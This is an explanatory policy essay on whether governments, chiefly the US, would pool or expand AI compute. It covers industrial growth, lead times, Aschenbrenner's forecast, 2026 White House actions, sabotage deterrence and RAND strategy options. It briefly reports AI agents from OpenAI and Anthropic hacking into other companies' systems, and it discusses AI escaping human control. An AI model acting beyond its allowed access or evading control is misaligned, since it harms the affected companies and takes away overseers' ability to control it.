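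In the industrial loop, AI and robots build more fabs, power stations and robot factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast this loop could run. If machines did all the work, growth would be limited by how quickly industry could make the equipment and materials it needs to expand. The article finds that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. The article's author, interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, describes this as the result under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

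AI compute tripled in 2025, which is faster growth than even an economy that doubled every year. The chip industry can outgrow the economy while it takes wafers, power and money from other uses and improves its designs. The industrial loop would matter more later, when little was left to take, because it could keep compute growing faster than today's economy could sustain.

The estimate describes an economy that is already fully automated, which would take time to achieve. Denain and Rivière find that the supply of precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current output but far fewer than the millions of people who work in construction. They expect the limit to rise, and AI could help design gears that are easier to make. People would still have to build the first robot factories.

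### Which lead times AI could shorten

AI systems doing research could quickly shorten work that is mainly thinking, but they would have much less effect on steps where people wait for a material to cool, set or pass through a machine.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| New chip design | Most of the design and checking | About four months to make the first chips |
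| Permits | Drafting and technical review | Public consultation, court cases and political decisions |
| Good yield at a new fab | Finding faults, and the number of test batches | Months of processing for each batch |
| EUV machines | Design changes and training of technicians | Polishing mirrors, assembly, testing and transport |
| Turbines and transformers | Factory planning and quality control | Casting, machining and winding large parts |
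| Data centres and power plants | Planning and, with robots, some of the labour | Earthworks, setting concrete and safety tests |

The two kinds of delay interact when engineers try to raise a fab's yield. Suppose they need four rounds of test wafers, and each round takes three months to make and one month to study, for a total of 16 months. AI that could study the results in a day would cut the total to 12 months. If the AI also understood the faults well enough to need only two rounds, the total would fall to six months.

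Extra chips could shorten such delays by running detailed simulations of machines and materials in place of some physical tests. The simulations would first need accurate measurements from real factories. TSMC, ASML and Zeiss have most of that data and might not share it, so a government may have to negotiate for access before its AI could help much.

### Before, during or after automation

Pooling chips to run AI researchers would gain little while people still did much of the work. Tadepalli's formula for research output, which leaves out experiments, shows how much the gain could depend on the share of work people do. This example assumes that a developer's chips can supply ten times as much research labour as its staff, and that pooling raises this to 50 times. The formula's outputs are multiples of what the staff could do without AI.

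| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Research output before pooling | Research output after pooling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.2 | 22% |
| 90% | 11 | 42 | 3.8× |
| 99% | 11 | 51 | 4.6× |

Before AI can automate research, the case for pooling compute rests on larger training runs and more experiments. The value of extra copies of the AI rises steeply when it can do somewhere between half and nine-tenths of research tasks. In this example, a developer that automated the last tenth without gaining chips would get almost nothing from it, because it would have no spare copies to do the new tasks.

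Once AI does all the research, the value of extra chips depends on how fast software would improve without them. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency on existing chips would take six months, and five times as many copies work five times as fast. Tadepalli's three values for the efficiency return then give these times for an eightfold improvement:

| Efficiency return | On existing chips | On five times the chips | Time saved |
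|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 (high) | 13 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.07 (central) | 17 months | 3 months | 14 months |
| 0.45 (low) | 53 months | 11 months | 42 months |

Extra chips save the most time when the loop is weak, because there is more time to save. The savings are upper limits, since many copies would duplicate each other's work. If five times as many copies only doubled the pace, the formula would give savings of 8, 9 and 14 months. The companies would also keep buying chips, which would reduce the advantage most in the slowest case.

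If the government took six months after full automation to pool chips, it would lose about five months of the saving in each case. That is half of the saving in the first row of the table, but about an eighth in the last. The best time to pool chips is therefore shortly before AI can do nearly all research, and the legal and engineering preparations would have to begin before then.

New fabs are more likely to be useful if AI progress is slow. A government that ordered one on the day AI automated research would wait years for the first chips, even if AI helped to build it. If the efficiency return is high, software running on existing chips would have improved many thousandfold by then. If it is low, research might still be short of compute, which would make the fab worth having. Nobody can yet tell which case applies, so a government that wanted new fabs to matter during automation would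 have to order them several years before it knew whether it needed them.

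## Whether governments would mobilise, and how rivals might respond

Hardware limits how fast a mobilisation could go, but a government would first have to decide to start one. The best-known argument that the US government will do so is Leopold Aschenbrenner's in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects a government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, whether or not it is a good idea.

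### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts from military power. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could then decide a war.

He expects officials to recognise this suddenly, as they did with COVID-19. In late February 2020 almost nobody took the virus seriously, he writes, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects the mood on AI to change around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. Proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated American AI companies could have the same effect.

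Aschenbrenner then argues that private companies could not look after such a system. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have the whole model, and he thinks companies probably can't prevent such theft without extensive help from US intelligence agencies. He also objects to one chief executive controlling such a powerful system, and fears that competition would push companies to take risks with it.

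He expects the state to take charge, though not through literal nationalisation. He imagines a joint venture between the government, cloud companies and AI developers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join, partly because they control parts of the chip supply chain.

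The merger would be a form of consolidation that companies could complete within months. The spending is harder to fit into Aschenbrenner's timetable. He writes of putting the economy on a war footing to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. Even 200 million H100-equivalents would cost about $7 trillion at 2026 prices and draw around 200 gigawatts, so a project that began in 2027 could not have them running by 2028.

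The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments that recognise the danger will take charge. Officials could agree that AI will decide wars and still prefer to regulate companies, buy from them or negotiate with China. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to act late and clumsily, which might leave it time only for consolidation.

### The case for buying and regulating

Critics reply that armies depend on many technologies, such as electricity, steel and computers, that private companies mostly make and sell mainly to civilians. Governments guard the last few steps of making a weapon, such as the design of a stealth bomber, and buy the rest. AI developers could likewise sell a general model to everyone, and the armed forces could combine it with their own secret data and tools.

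The comparison with electricity is flawed because a model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file, and the thief would get the product of the entire training run. The government therefore has a reason to help protect AI companies much earlier in the process than it does with steelmakers. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard data centres under contract, while each company still ran itself and kept its own chips. Unlike pooling the companies' chips, such a contract would add no computing power to any programme.

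Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's concern about executives who can release powerful AI on their own authority, but she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is itself controversial. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find most Americans uncomfortable with the policy. A government takeover might therefore shift power from executives to the government without making it less concentrated. She also points out that a released AI model can do damage later, through anybody who misuses it, whereas a nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader launches it.

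Aschenbrenner's case for urgency also depends on his timeline. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that desperate measures to win a race by 2027 become unnecessary if scientists and policymakers have more time. A decade would let researchers make AI safer and governments build some trust.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a forecasting workshop on the government's role with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. Participants considered an AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, reports the results in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Participants doubted that the government could manage such a project directly, because AI specialists are dispersed and private companies lead the field, but they thought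 companies needed its help against espionage. Laye concludes that a "Manhattan Project 2.0" was not feasible and was also incompatible with the Trump administration's view of the government's role in the economy.

This is a second-hand account of eleven people's views from before the events of 2026. Their doubts were about management and politics, while Berg and Ho asked what the hardware would allow if politics were no obstacle, so the two results are compatible.

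Laye prefers a programme like Operation Warp Speed. The government would set objectives and tests, fund a few ambitious research projects, coordinate computing power and infrastructure, and protect the work from foreign spies. Private companies would keep their leading role. He is certain that this would produce the automated researcher within a year, but doesn't estimate how many chips or how much power it would need. Warp Speed could use existing vaccine factories, but the most advanced chip and memory factories are already almost full.

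### What the US government did in 2026

The events of 2026 partly tested Aschenbrenner's forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which is close to one of the demonstrations he thought would lead to a government project. The government responded by asking companies to control their AI better.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which sets voluntary standards, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

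*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock. The force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. The latest report, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, says officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord.

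| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and AI companies sign the accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 15 October | The force adopts its charter |
| 31 December | Deadline for companies to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will monitor their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards, and target date for board committees to review compliance |
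| About 12 February 2027 | The force's 120 days end |

None of these steps gives an AI programme more computing power. Trump repeated his support for rapid data centre construction when he announced the accord, but companies would still pay for the data centres and decide how to use them. The main federal measures on computing power, the permit order and the Genesis Mission, date from 2025, so they cannot be responses to these incidents.

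The task force could still make a later mobilisation easier. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should make such warnings compulsory. Officials might then hear of an important development sooner, although the system is for security failures and might not cover a breakthrough in capability. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A mobilisation would need authorisation from Congress to pay for chips and factories.

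At the December meeting, officials also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. That assessment may well be right, and it shows that officials can look at an alarming result and decide against emergency action.

So far, events in 2026 fit the critics' view better than Aschenbrenner's, but the evidence is limited. His predicted dates run to 2028, and the hacking incidents were failures of control, which naturally call for more oversight. Officials might act very differently if a demonstration showed that AI could give one country a decisive weapon.

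### Slowing down

Some people in the industry responded to the same events by asking for slower progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of losing control of AI and called on developers to pace their new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Trump dismissed the concerns and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. In December, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported that he still believed nobody could slow AI development.

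Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go much further than Amodei. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and believe that AI far beyond human ability would by default escape human control. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and then to use it. They compare this with three other scenarios and rate the risks of each:

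| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, similar to today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate a national project well on misuse, because one central programme could apply safeguards and keep its models away from terrorists. They rate it badly on war, because rivals would see it as a bid for control of the world's AI. The project would also have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage without losing control of its AI or letting a small group seize power. Barnett and Scher consider this unacceptably dangerous. The ratings are their judgements, and a reader who thinks AI will be easier to control would rate the project less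 harshly. They also admit that the halt would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

Restraint and mobilisation would both require a government to know where the chips are. A government that had pooled its country's chips could fairly easily stop its own largest training runs, though it would have less reason to do so.

Computing power could keep growing even if training slowed. If developers paused their largest runs while companies kept building data centres, a government that later abandoned the pause could attempt a much bigger jump in the scale of training.

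### How rivals could match or obstruct a programme

A government deciding whether to mobilise would also have to consider how other countries might respond. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, says in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan Project-style effort makes sense if the only goal is for the United States to lead, but that it might push China to race as well. A moratorium, he says, could let China or another country get ahead.

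China could respond by pooling its chips. If China's 15% share of AI supercomputer performance also held for all the AI chips running at the end of 2025, a Chinese project could have gathered 1.8 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI was using. If the United States had pooled its chips too, it would have had about five times as many as China.

These figures are rough, but they show why each side might fear the other's consolidation. China could catch up with the leading American company by consolidating the chips it already has, and the United States could restore its lead in the same way. Each government might therefore see its own project as defensive.

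Rivals could also withhold parts or tamper with them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of the security of a possible national programme, focuses more on tampering. It warns that components from existing supply chains could bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools into the project's data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years, so a government in a hurry would have to choose between using suspect parts and waiting for trusted ones. China could remove the first option by banning exports, as it did with Nexperia's chips in 2025.

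In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming, lasting advantage is itself a security risk. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient so that neither side has as much to gain from attacking it. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that countries become hard to predict when they act on fears about the future. Critics of Aschenbrenner similarly say that he makes a government race more likely by describing it as inevitable.

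Rivals might also cooperate. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would also want to keep terrorists from misusing AI. But the nuclear agreement doesn't require either side to give up any chips, so it is weak evidence of whether they would limit their computing power.

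### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that could not keep up might attack the programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tries to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The state could lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten every other state. If every government expects sabotage, none should make the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare the idea to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers.

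*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, disputes almost every part of this. It argues that a threat to attack another great power over its AI research is not credible, that an attacker might face hundreds of targets with poor intelligence about which ones mattered, and that neither side would have a clear line for judging when an attack was justified. It recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead.

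The lack of a clear line is a particular problem for a compute mobilisation. Even public spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP could look much like another year of private growth, and rivals could mistake a surge in private construction for a secret state programme.

The damage from an attack would also depend on how many sites it destroyed. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre had about 8% of the server power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing at its 2025 rate, an 8% loss would set it back by less than a month. Destroying the five largest sites would remove 28%, or three to four months of growth. These estimates assume that hardware deliveries continue and that the surviving sites can take over the work. An attacker could do more lasting damage by destroying large transformers or the fabs in Taiwan, which would take years to replace.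 Secretly corrupting a training run might also be more effective than bombing a data centre, because engineers could waste months before they noticed.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the basic versions, the equilibrium tends to be mutual sabotage, meaning neither side can do better by changing course alone. When Root adds risks that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as an AI escaping control, conditions for cooperation can appear. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns to each outcome, so they are better evidence of what could make cooperation attractive than of what either government will do.

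### How much warning rivals would get

Rivals can obstruct a mobilisation only if they can detect it. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and other public records to follow large data centres from the time builders clear the land. A foreign intelligence agency could presumably see more. A gigawatt site also needs a power plant or heavy transmission lines, and turbine orders appear in manufacturers' backlogs years before delivery.

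Public records show less about what happens inside data centres. Satellite images cannot show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, so a government could start to consolidate compute without changing anything visible from space. But if it took enough chips, millions of users would lose their service and might guess why.

A government could consolidate existing chips within months, leaving rivals little time to respond. Building new fabs and power stations would give rivals years of warning, long enough to start their own programmes or plan an attack. A government that feared sabotage might therefore prefer to pool existing chips, even if new fabs would give it more compute later.

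Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage can restrain countries only while AI projects are visible and vulnerable. Both conditions probably hold now, since training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but better algorithms could change that. Security would also have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments see how far the project has got.

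### What the exercises suggest

RAND has also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the US president. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

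Participants often recommended investing public money and relaxing energy regulations, which would be steps towards a mobilisation. Some suggested giving AI companies access to secret government data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Participants more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

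The participants also had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true, which would be a central problem in any real proof of concept. A company asking for state support has a reason to exaggerate, so the government would need its own experts and tests to check the company's claims.

The scenario should have included a few calculations to test the Chinese programme. At American prices, $200 billion would buy about 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to fill a site that large, and building one normally takes longer than 12 months. China would therefore have to rely mostly on chips it already had. This makes the scenario more useful for studying how officials react to a claim about AGI than for judging whether the claim is realistic.

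RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. Another of its games, described in RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), explores how national leaders might behave as AGI spreads through their economies and armed forces. Exercises like these can show what information officials lack and which beliefs lead them to disagree. They cannot give the probability of a mobilisation, however many times people play them, because the designers choose the crisis. Participants also don't have to get a budget through Congress or live with the consequences of a war. Aschenbrenner's scenario has a similar limit. It describes one way events could lead to a government project, and readers can check each step, but its detail doesn't make it more likely to come true.

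### Keeping options open

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for a government that does not know which of these futures it faces. The paper, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), sets out seven possible strategies. The last column gives their likely effects on computing power, inferred from the descriptions.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Likely role of a compute mobilisation |
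|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other programmes | Central |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Partners pool their compute |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and incident reports | Small |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set limits | None, but inspectors would have to track chips |
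| Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | None |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements if all else fails | None |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition drive progress | Companies expand on their own |

The best choice depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people can coexist with very advanced AI, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress rival programmes. The possibility of a decisive lead matters most for a compute mobilisation, because without it a costly national project might give a country only a short advantage.

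RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy of preparing for several outcomes before committing to one. The preparations include learning who has how much computing power, developing ways to verify international agreements and writing emergency plans. In RAND's video *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (4 December 2026), Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late closes off options.

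Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in September that American policy mostly resembled acceleration, with money going into speed and very little into safety. The accord and the planned reporting system have since added parts of the preparedness strategy, but the government still encourages companies to build as fast as they can.

Emergency plans and a register of chips would cost little and let a government consolidate compute quickly. Keeping open the option to expand compute would cost much more, because the government would have to order new fabs, or guarantee to buy their output, years before the uncertainties were resolved. If the breakthrough never came, the government could sell the chips to ordinary customers, though perhaps at a large loss.
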